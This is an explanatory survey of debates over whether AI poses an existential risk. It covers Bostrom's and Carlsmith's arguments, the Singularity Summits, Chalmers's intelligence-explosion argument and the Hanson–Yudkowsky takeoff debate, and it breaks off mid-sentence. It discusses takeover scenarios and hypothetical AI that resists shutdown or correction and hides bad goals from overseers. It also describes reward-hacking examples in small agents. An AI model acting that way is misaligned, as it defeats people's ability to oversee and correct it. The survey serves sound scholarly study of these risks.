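# Public and academic debates over whether AI poses an existential risk

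## The claim in dispute and the argument for it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's future. Since 2006, computer scientists, philosophers, economists, psychologists and technology executives have argued about it at conferences, on blogs, in staged debates and on livestreams. The concerned side considers the risk serious, while the skeptical side considers it negligible or thinks nobody needs to act on it yet. Much of the disagreement is about a single argument, and opponents often have different steps of it in mind.

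### What the terms mean

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012). He defines it as a threat that would end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or would permanently and drastically ruin its prospects of developing well. Besides extinction, this includes humanity stagnating forever or building a technologically mature civilization with a flaw that nobody can undo. A war that killed a billion people would not qualify if civilization recovered.

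Authors differ on how much humanity must lose for a catastrophe to count as existential. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, counts the permanent disempowerment of roughly all of humanity. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, counts extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It does not count a world in which AI systems govern but people keep a good deal of freedom in private life, though Carlsmith's definition would.

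A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. "Intelligence" in this literature mostly means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, and it does not include wisdom or kindness.

Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want, but published definitions do not all cover the same systems. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) compares several in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Some define a goal as misaligned if it is undesirable from a human point of view, and others if it departs from what the designers wanted. A machine that carried out a murderous designer's wishes would be misaligned under the first definition but aligned under the second. The argument below is about designers who fail to get what they intended, so it does not cover deliberate misuse.

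P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The number means little without a date and a definition. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, the chance that most humans die because of one at 11%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. A journalist could report any of these as his p(doom), and surveys of experts have the same problem.

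### The argument in five premises

Versions of the argument differ in how finely they cut it. Cappelen and colleagues manage with two premises, Carlsmith uses six. In five it runs:

1. People can build AI that exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.
2. Such AI could gain decisive power over humanity, perhaps quickly.
3. Its goals may differ from ours.
4. Most goals would give it reason to resist correction.
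5. We may fail to notice the difference, or fail to correct it in time.

Conclusion: AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

The claim that AI can surpass humans is probably stronger than the argument needs. Cappelen and colleagues point out that millions of AI systems of merely human ability, controlling weapons and large parts of the economy, could also end up in a destructive contest with people. Carlsmith also does not think the worry depends on a sudden takeoff, or on one confined to a single project. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far above it, and it might last days or decades.

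Premise 2 depends on a link between intelligence and power. People worried about AI often support this link with an analogy. The fate of chimpanzees depends on humans because humans are more intelligent, so humans should be cautious about building something more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith finds the analogy suggestive but badly flawed. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. Engineers will also have considerable control over how they make AI, whereas chimpanzees had none over how humans evolved.

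Premise 3, that the machine's goals may differ from ours, draws on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom formulated in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a machine could plan brilliantly with the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach. If the thesis is right, sufficient intelligence would not ensure that a machine adopted good goals. The thesis is compatible with the existence of moral truths, and even with the view that fully grasping them would move an agent to act on them. It requires only that an agent could plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty is needed to grasp them fully.

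Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in a general sense in the premise that machines will surpass us, but in a purely instrumental sense in the premise that intelligence can be combined with any goal. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. This looks right, because a machine that is good only at achieving its goals could still outmaneuver the people who oversee it.

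However, the orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom carefully states it, is about what is logically possible, not how often real training goes wrong. People concerned about existential risk draw on experiments with small systems to address that question, and Thorstad collects several of these. Researchers rewarded one agent for minimizing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. This is an example of reward mis-specification, in which designers reward a proxy for what they want. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, also learned the goal of collecting keys. In a setting with plenty of keys, it hoarded them and ignored the chests. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the reward was sound but what the agent learned from it generalized badly to new conditions.

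Thorstad accepts all this but denies that it does much to support the argument. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To cause disaster, a system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humanity, or value something else so highly that it would accept any amount of that harm. No tomato experiment shows misalignment that severe. Premise 3 is therefore easy to defend as stated, but the version that would make catastrophe likely is still in dispute.

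Premise 4, on resistance to correction, rests on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that most final goals give an agent reasons to survive, keep its present goal and gain resources. If someone switches the agent off or gives it a new goal, it will do less to achieve its current one. In the usual illustration, a robot sent to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off. According to *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), conventional accounts of the danger often depend on this thesis and the orthogonality thesis. The paper contrasts the decisive catastrophes in those accounts with an accumulative kind, in which smaller harms build up.

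Bostrom moves in one sentence from the claim that certain things would help with many goals to the claim that many intelligent agents will pursue them. Thorstad argues that the second claim does not follow from the first. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he also cares about other people and the law, so he does not rob banks. Even an agent that does seek power need not seek enough to disempower humanity permanently. This objection is fair, but it does not refute premise 4, which claims only that a system would have a reason to resist, and reasons can be outweighed. How easily they are outweighed depends on what else the system values. How much premise 4 supports the argument therefore depends on the degree of misalignment, which is the weak point of premise 3.

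Engineers constantly correct defective machines, so premise 5 needs an explanation of why people would not catch the fault in an AI system in time. Thorstad, a critic of the argument, lists two reasons they might not: researchers still find even current systems hard to interpret, and a system with bad goals may have an incentive to hide them. Carlsmith draws a contrast with nuclear accidents, where contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or to evade the people containing it. Cappelen and colleagues add that more powerful systems require more reliable safeguards, and that there are limits to how reliable safeguards can be.

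Their paper also asks how humanity might survive. A scientific barrier or a government ban on the research might prevent anyone from building the dangerous systems. Powerful AI might have goals that keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system without such goals. Any one of these would be enough. A skeptic who says which one he is relying on shows his opponent which premise to defend, but skeptics rarely do this in live debates.

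### Four questions that debaters run together

Debaters who ask whether AI "is an existential risk" may be asking whether a catastrophe is possible, how probable it is, when it could come, or whether it deserves priority now, though they treat these as one question.

The five premises are worded with "can", "could" and "may", so they establish only a possibility. To get a probability, one has to restate each premise as a claim about what will happen and assign it a number. Carlsmith does this, conditioning each premise on the ones before it, and multiplies the numbers. The multiplication explains much of why reasonable people reach very different estimates. Someone who gives each of five such premises an 80% chance arrives at 33%, and someone who gives each 50% arrives at 3%, though neither holds an extreme view on any single premise.

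Carlsmith considers the risk by 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, so their figures for p(doom) would not be comparable even if they agreed on every premise. Carlsmith notes that his main arguments do not depend on the date. If a skeptic showed that superintelligence is a century away, there would be more time to prepare, but the premises would not be refuted.

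The priority a risk deserves can be almost entirely independent of its probability. Bostrom supposes that Earth could support at least 10^16 future human lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) is then worth 10^8 lives in expectation, a hundred times the value of saving a million people. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on counting people who do not yet exist at full value and on being able to tell a project that lowers the risk by 10^-8 from one that raises it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs a skeptical argument that is also purely about priority. It holds that AI threatens humanity only through human frailty, which we have reason to reduce anyway, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios of AI takeover. This conclusion could hold even if takeover were fairly likely,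 but only if the remedies for human frailty were enough to prevent it, which is doubtful.

Andrew Ng and Carlsmith seem to disagree, but they are answering different questions. Ng, a machine-learning researcher, has compared fear of superintelligence to worry about overpopulation on Mars. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) reports his view that the future is too uncertain for such concerns to be meaningful and that more immediate, better-defined problems come first. Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year later. But he expressly leaves out what anyone can do about the risk today and how that work compares with other causes, which are the questions Ng addresses. One could accept the 10% and still agree with Ng that useful work has to wait. An answer to Ng therefore has to address preparation. *AI Risk Skepticism*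 quotes a reply that does this by offering a different comparison, a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people will breathe there.

Most of the disagreement over existential risk seems to be real, rather than a result of people talking past each other. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast and to compare optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones, in 9,182 pairs. The models classified 82% of the pairs as incompatible. The figure is rough because it comes from one podcast and relies on the models' classifications.

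### The main debates, 2006–2026

The last column gives the premise that the skeptical side mainly attacked, or the subject of the dispute if no premise was the main target.

| Date | Parties | Medium | Premise chiefly attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2006 | Ray Kurzweil, Douglas Hofstadter, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others | Singularity Summit, Stanford University | 1: AI can surpass humans |
| Nov–Dec 2008; June 2011 | Robin Hanson (economist); Eliezer Yudkowsky (AI theorist) | Blog *Overcoming Bias*, then a live debate | 2: power, gained quickly |
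| Feb 2009 | AI researchers under Eric Horvitz | Panel meeting at Asilomar, California | 1 and 2 |
| Nov 2014 | Jaron Lanier (computer scientist); Stuart Russell, Steven Pinker and others | Online magazine *Edge* | 1 |
| Sept–Nov 2016 | Oren Etzioni; Allan Dafoe and Russell | *MIT Technology Review* | 1, chiefly its timing |
| Oct 2016–Dec 2017 | Maciej Cegłowski, Kevin Kelly and François Chollet (technologists); Yudkowsky | A talk and essays | 1 and 2 |
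| July 2017 | Mark Zuckerberg; Elon Musk | Livestream and Twitter | None: whether warnings are responsible |
| Sept–Oct 2019 | Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador; Russell and Yoshua Bengio | Magazine article, then Facebook | 4: reason to resist correction |
| June 2020 | Pinker (psychologist); Russell | Future of Life Institute podcast | 3: goals may differ |
| From March 2023 | Tyler Cowen (economist); Scott Alexander, Zvi Mowshowitz and others | Blogs | None: whether the argument needs a formal model |
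| June 2023 | LeCun and Melanie Mitchell; Bengio and Max Tegmark | Munk Debate, Toronto | Several, with the burden of proof |
| Aug 2023 | George Hotz (programmer); Yudkowsky | Livestream | 2 |
| Oct 2023 | Ng and LeCun; Geoffrey Hinton | X, formerly Twitter | None: the motives behind the warnings |
| 2024–2026 | Liron Shapira and guests, among them Vitalik Buterin (2025) and the streamer Destiny (2026) | Online show *Doom Debates* | Varies with the guest |

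## Whether superintelligence is a serious hypothesis or a myth: summits, panels and Edge, 2006–2015

In 2006 few academics treated superintelligence as a subject for research, so the first public disputes about premise 1, that AI can surpass humans, were also about whether the claim was worth debating.

The usual word at the time was "singularity". In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers separates a loose sense, in which accelerating technology has unpredictable consequences, from a strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He uses the word for something in between, an intelligence explosion, in which AI ability rises rapidly because AI systems improve AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good had described the mechanism in 1965. A machine better than any human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better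 machine than humans could, and that machine could do the same.

People who dismissed superintelligence as unscientific had several complaints. Some objected that nobody had defined the terms, or that the evidence consisted of computer hardware trends, which show little about software. Some thought the believers had found a new religion. Others meant only that an intelligence explosion was very unlikely, but that answer is no reason to stop asking the question.

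### From a Stanford stage to a professional panel

The first Singularity Summit brought enthusiasts and doubters together at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. According to the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, the speakers included Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, the environmental writer Bill McKibben and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had published *The Singularity Is Near* the year before. In the announcement, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, Todd Davies of the university's Symbolic Systems Program wrote that some people were working to hasten the singularity while others thought it unlikely or dangerous.

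Davies's program organized the day, and three groups friendly to the idea co-sponsored it, including the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute's representative Tyler Emerson wrote to correct Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, insisting that the summit was a Stanford event, not the institute's. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* nevertheless names MIRI, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel as the founders.

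The skeptics had different objections. An attendee's report, *Is the singularity near?* (2006), counts Hofstadter among the less hostile skeptics, and he had taken the subject seriously enough to organize symposia on it in 1999 and 2000. According to Chalmers's summary of Hofstadter's writing from the period, he distrusted forecasts that extend hardware trends and any date only decades away. McKibben wanted society to forgo the most radical technologies, which makes sense only if they might work. Sebastian Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, mostly described Stanley, the driverless car that had won a US government race in 2005, and said little about the singularity.

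The summits continued until 2012 and, according to MIRI, usually drew more than 800 people. Later programs included more working scientists, such as Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who spoke in 2010, the year they co-founded the AI company DeepMind. But most of the scientists spoke about their own fields, and debates were rare. Kurzweil debated the science writer John Horgan in 2008, and in 2010 Terry Sejnowski and Dennis Bray debated whether computers would soon emulate biological systems realistically. By 2011 the program included talks on regenerative medicine, economic stagnation and the history of Bayes's theorem, and only Yudkowsky's talk mentioned AI safety in its title.

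A panel of AI researchers gave a collective opinion in 2009. Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), had commissioned a study of long-term AI futures, and AAAI asked the panel to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties" about them. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Horvitz and his co-chair Bart Selman. Thrun was also a member, as were Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both later argued in public against alarm. The best-known advocates of the superintelligence hypothesis, Kurzweil, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, were not members.

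After several months of email and phone calls, the panel's members met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. One subgroup considered the pace and control of AI, while others dealt with nearer-term problems, such as privacy and malware, and with law and ethics. Horvitz and Selman (2009) report in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the group was skeptical overall about an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control. The group suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It still saw value in research on verifying how complex systems behave.

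Horvitz and Selman do not explain that comfort. They come closest when they remark that AI scientists themselves found progress somewhat disappointing, which supports a long wait better than a permanent barrier. Some panelists also asked for research to define "intelligence explosion" better, so the panel had probably not tested the claim very hard, although one can reasonably doubt every version of a vague claim. The panel's finding is good evidence of what leading researchers believed in 2009, but much weaker evidence about premise 1.

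In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traces the much longer study of that name to the panel. About five years after Asilomar, Selman described a change of mind among "a good fraction" of AI researchers in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*. He recalled that in 2009 they had felt no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside the field alarmist. By the time of the slides, progress seemed to be accelerating, chiefly because machines had begun to see and hear, whereas the self-driving car Stanley had driven around "blind".

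Selman attributed the shift to results and mentioned no new argument. Deep learning, the method behind much of the progress, relied on core ideas from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Researchers had not predicted this, and many had given up on neural networks. Deep learning's success was evidence that hardware had been holding AI back, which Hofstadter and Chalmers had both doubted. Selman still saw no consensus on what to do.

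### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

A definition of the kind some panelists wanted appeared in 2010. Chalmers had spoken at the 2009 summit, and he developed his ideas in a paper for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He lets AI stand for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

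1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Conclusion: there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to go ahead.

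To support his first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to simulate it closely, and that a close simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block had argued that a simulated brain might have no mind. Chalmers avoids that dispute by measuring intelligence by behavior alone, since a machine that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

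The second premise depends on how people first make AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but he notes that getting better at it would not produce geniuses. Simulating a brain more exactly does not help either, because a perfect copy is no more intelligent than the original. Programming and machine learning look much more promising, because programmers can improve almost every program they write, and learning algorithms too.

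The argument depends most on its third premise, which needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, then after 49 generations the newest system is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no system is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

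Some researchers deny that intelligence is a single thing one can measure, so Chalmers restates the argument without that assumption. He considers a capacity such as programming ability, where G(x) is how much of it a system x has and G′(x) is the most of it that x could give to a system it creates. If people can build a system with δ times their own G, where δ is greater than 1, and G′ rises at least in proportion to G from then on, the nth generation will, absent defeaters, have at least δⁿ times the human level. Other abilities, such as skill at science or warfare, will also explode only if they rise with G. Chalmers expects many to do so but regards the extent as an open question.

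Chalmers's conclusion is more modest than Kurzweil's forecasts. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He thought the most likely obstacle was that people might choose not to build such systems. But when he discussed this at West Point, the US military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that their government would not prevent the research, because a foreign power might then build them first.

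Chalmers's argument bears on premise 1 and on how quickly AI could gain power. It does not establish any danger, since he leaves open whether the result would be good or bad. But he states the hypothesis precisely enough that a skeptic has to choose a premise to reject, which answers the complaint about undefined terms.

### What the critics attacked

The journal published 26 replies. By Chalmers's rough count in *The Singularity: A Reply*, about 15 endorsed a singularity or discussed it sympathetically, three were mildly skeptical and seven rejected it outright. The replies all came from one symposium, so the counts are weak evidence of academic opinion in general. Only three of the seven outright skeptics engaged with his premises in detail, which is more informative than the counts.

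Two sympathizers, Carl Shulman and Bostrom, made the best objection to the evolutionary argument. Even if evolution produced intelligence on only one planet in a trillion, any beings able to ask how it arose would live on that planet, and they could wrongly conclude from their own history that intelligence evolves easily. Chalmers accepted that this worry, together with doubts about evolution's complexity, made the argument less secure. He gave it a secondary role and relied mainly on brain simulation to support the premise.

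The AI researcher Drew McDermott attacked the third premise by pointing out that a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule this out, because each generation in his series must exceed the last by at least a fixed amount. He is right about the definitions, but he still has to defend the proportionality thesis to show that anyone will ever build such a generation.

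McDermott also doubted that any method is extendible without limit. In *Theorem (informal statement)* (2012), he claimed that no method is extendible in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP, which would mean that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most computer scientists think they can't. Chalmers's better answer to the doubt about limits is that his argument needs an extendible method only for the short step from AI to AI+, after which the more intelligent systems could find new methods.

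A teacher in an audience at Berkeley offered a parody that tests the proportionality thesis better than most of the published replies. In the parody, a superteacher surpasses every existing teacher. Because training teachers is itself a kind of teaching, the superteacher could train a still better one, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects this. The obvious explanation is that pupils' brains limit the gains, and that a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who teach 10% better. Anyone who believes in an intelligence explosion therefore has to show how designing machines differs from teaching. One relevant difference is that an engineer can replace the hardware.

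Chalmers was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis, because he suspected that his argument depended largely on it. Thorstad has since argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Chalmers and Bostrom both rely on growth assumptions that lack enough support. Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated a related question in 2008.

Other commentators objected to spending time on the subject. McDermott thought environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war was more important, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought our dependence on the internet was. Chalmers replied that even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it, and that this would leave plenty of others to think about the internet and the environment. Chalmers and Dennett discussed superintelligence again in March 2019 before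 more than 1,200 people in Brooklyn. *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019) introduces the event.

### Whether the fear works like a religion

By 2014 the argument had a much larger audience. Bostrom had published his book *Superintelligence*, and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had warned of the dangers of AI. On 14 November the online magazine *Edge* published a talk in reply, *The Myth Of AI*. Lanier (2014) criticises the "mythology" around AI techniques but does not object to the techniques themselves, some of which he had worked on. He compares the moment when machines surpass people to the end of days, and superintelligence to a god who runs the world and whom everyone must fear.

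He also thinks this mythology serves an elite, as religions have often served a priesthood. Machine translation depends on fresh examples from millions of human translators, but companies present the result as the work of a freestanding intelligence and don't pay the translators.

The comparison with religion has some basis. The New Atlantis reported that at the 2009 summit, the master of ceremonies introduced Kurzweil as the reason everyone was there, and a few people tried to start a standing ovation. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum*, a skeptic who was 54 and had a bad knee admitted that he would love to believe in the singularity, but he thought the brain was far too complex for anyone to copy soon.

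None of this shows that a premise is false, since a belief can resemble a religious one, or be held for bad reasons, and still be true. Lanier's comparison is more useful against testimony. If Musk and Hawking were alarmed because people have always been ready to expect the end of the world, their alarm is weaker evidence of danger. The comparison does not weaken an argument that readers can check for themselves, such as Chalmers's. The point about translators concerns who profits from the way companies describe AI, and it could be right even if superintelligence were ten years away.

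Lanier addresses the link between intelligence and power with a thought experiment about cheap assassination drones that anyone can print. He sees no important difference between teenagers or terrorists sending the drones out to kill people and an AI system doing the same. He concludes that the danger lies in the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world, and that society should control the drones instead of worrying about the algorithm.

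MIRI replied in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* that this is like saying humans rule the planet because of their actuators rather than their intelligence. The reply identifies the weak point in Lanier's argument, which stipulates that the AI does exactly what the teenagers do. A more intelligent adversary would be dangerous because it would do something different, such as acquiring more drones or evading the people trying to stop it. Lanier's practical advice still holds, since controls on deadly hardware would help in both scenarios.

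Lanier's objection to forecasts is stronger. He points out that nobody knows how the brain represents most kinds of thought, so nobody knows how far away the goal is, and even accelerating progress can't tell us when we will reach it. The physicist Lee Smolin complained in his comment on Lanier that the people worried about AI seemed to offer only a prediction from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. These objections weaken Kurzweil's dates more than they weaken Chalmers's position, because Chalmers allows centuries.

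MIRI denied relying on exponential progress. In a survey of the most-cited AI scientists, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050, and MIRI's author wrote that he and Bostrom put more weight on later years. MIRI argued for starting safety work early because it might take several decades. It also denied predicting that AI would be malicious, which was Pinker's complaint.

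Its third correction concerned Kevin Kelly, a technology writer who could not see how an AI system would benefit from making itself unalterable. MIRI answered by citing instrumental convergence, the thesis behind premise 4. Kelly had also claimed that no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted. MIRI countered with the example of the automated trading programs that had nearly bankrupted the firm Knight Capital.

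Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, acknowledged in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* that correcting a misreading of the argument does not prove it. He wrote that the technical problems might come to look less daunting, or that governments might cooperate as they had to protect the ozone layer.

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the leading AI textbook, joined the exchange on *Edge* with *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). The title recalls the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called atomic power "moonshine" in 1933, shortly before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. As Muehlhauser summarizes it, Russell's case rests on premises 3 and 4, neither of which requires a deity or a predicted date for superintelligence. Russell's standing made him harder for the skeptics to dismiss, and critics could no longer say that all the warnings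 came from outside the field, as Selman remembered his colleagues saying in 2009.

*Edge* then made the subject its annual question for 2015, "What do you think about machines that think?" Nearly 200 people answered, according to *What to think about machines that think* (Bensinger, 2015). The prompt, which Gizmodo reproduced in part, also asked whether AIs would expect civil rights and what kind of government they would choose for us. These questions were too broad for the contributors to be testing a single hypothesis.

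Some essays did bear on the question, including "Mistaking Performance for Competence" by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had also commented on Lanier. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* reprints his example of a program that labels a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. The label is no evidence that the program knows much about babies and toys, though it is natural to assume so because a person who gave that label would. The example is a reason to be careful with evidence like Selman's, since many of his colleagues had come to expect human-level AI largely because machines were starting to see. It gives no reason to think that people will never build superintelligence.

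## Whether AI could improve itself suddenly: Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008 and after

Chalmers allowed decades for AI to go from beating the best human to superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought it might take weeks or even hours, and that a single project could do it alone and become more powerful than the rest of the world. The economist Robin Hanson thought this very unlikely. In late 2008 they argued about it on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they shared, and MIRI later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Their dispute was about premise 2, that AI could gain decisive power over humanity, perhaps quickly.

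### Speed and concentration

Takeoffs can differ in speed and in concentration, which is how much of the gain ends up with one project. A very fast takeoff could still leave thousands of firms and governments roughly level with one another. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, notes in its textbook that people often use "fast takeoff", "hard takeoff" and "foom" interchangeably, and none of these terms specifies how many projects take off.

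The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, recalls Hanson as expecting gradual change, like the agricultural or industrial revolution. That is fair about the run-up, but Hanson also expected the world economy to double every week to every month once the next such revolution had happened, which would not seem gradual to people living through it.

Above all, Hanson denied that one small project could outgrow everyone else. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly, and without warning, go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%. The two agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that it carried almost unprecedented risk, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly.

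### UberTool and the growth modes

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp. Some tools help people make other tools, and occasionally a set of tools improve one another especially fast. UberTool believes it has found such a set. It plans to spend millions on using the tools to improve one another, keep the main improvements to itself, and emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince a venture capitalist that this plan had even a tiny chance. He argued that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and he counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

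The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Yet the tools never made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have saved the project, since most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better.

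Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough. Better tools helped the engineers but didn't improve their brains, which did most of the work. In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013), the statistician Olle Häggström illustrated this with rough numbers. Writing might take up 2% of research, so even a perfect word processor would save at most 2%. The thinking done inside an AI might make up 90% of research.

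If the AI's thinking took no time, research would go ten times as fast. Further gains would then be limited by the remaining tenth of the time, which goes to things such as logistics outside the machine. An improved AI might find ways to speed up that part too, but one could say the same of better word processors. Häggström mostly found Yudkowsky more convincing than Hanson, but he was not sure that Yudkowsky had answered this objection. François Chollet later made bottlenecks central to his critique.

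Hanson also listed conditions that help the best competitor pull far ahead: quality depends on a few crucial choices, early wins bring resources for later ones, and rivals can learn little about what the leader is doing. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but the pioneers of farming and industry gained much less dominance. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in those later transitions. Yudkowsky agreed with every item on the list and added recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement.

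Hanson based his forecast of a much faster economy on the history of growth. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he wrote that animal brains doubled in size about every thirty million years. Humanity then went through three modes of growth, with doubling times of about a quarter of a million years under foraging, a thousand years under farming and fifteen years under industry. Each transition took less time than one doubling in the previous mode. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson put the farming figure at 900 years, which makes industrial growth about 60 times as fast.

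Hanson expected another jump in the economy's growth rate. If it matched the industrial one, the economy's doubling time would fall from fifteen years to about three months. If it matched the roughly 250-fold jump from foraging to farming, the doubling time would fall to about three weeks. His forecast of a week to a month therefore relies on the larger jumps in a very short series. Häggström objected that there were too few data points and too little explanation of why the pattern should continue.

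Yudkowsky objected that Hanson was extending a trend produced by human brains into a period when something else would be doing the thinking. He argued that engineers who thought a million times faster should make faster progress, whatever the earlier trend. This is a good reason to distrust Hanson's numbers, but it doesn't provide replacements. Hanson himself put the probability that the series would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half.

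### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky's theory starts with what he calls optimization power, the ability to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. Car parts put together at random would almost never form a vehicle. An engineer hits that target on purpose, and natural selection hits comparable ones by trial and error.

Yudkowsky then separates the process that does the optimizing from the things it produces. Evolution produced cats and butterflies, which did not change how evolution works. There were a few exceptions, such as sex, and he thinks evolution sped up after each one. Humans likewise invented science and writing while the brain stayed much the same. An AI that could rewrite its own source code would be different, he argues, because each improvement could also make it better at improving itself. A weak system would gain nothing from this ability, much as a chimpanzee would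 gain nothing from being able to rewire its own brain, but above some threshold each gain would lead to more gains.

The obvious objection is that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Yudkowsky replied that the selection pressure on our ancestors was roughly constant, and that evolution does not seem to have needed exponentially more time for each improvement. This is some evidence that improvements did not get steeply harder to find between ape and human, but much weaker evidence about improvements beyond the human level, which engineers or machines would have to make by other means. Yudkowsky called his reasoning analogical and claimed to draw only qualitative conclusions from it.

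Hanson's best reply was that the theory so far had no implications for how unequally people would share the gains. He was right, because if self-improvement speeds up optimization, it would do so for a thousand competing AI systems as well as for one.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, came closer to an answer by describing ways a steady process can produce a sudden jump. In a cascade, one advance opens the way to a different one, as farming led to trade, debt records and writing. In a cycle, a process's output feeds back into it. His example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of uranium and graphite. Whether a reaction grows depends on the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies away if that number is 0.9994, but at 1.0006, which the team reached with layer 57, it doubled every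 two minutes.

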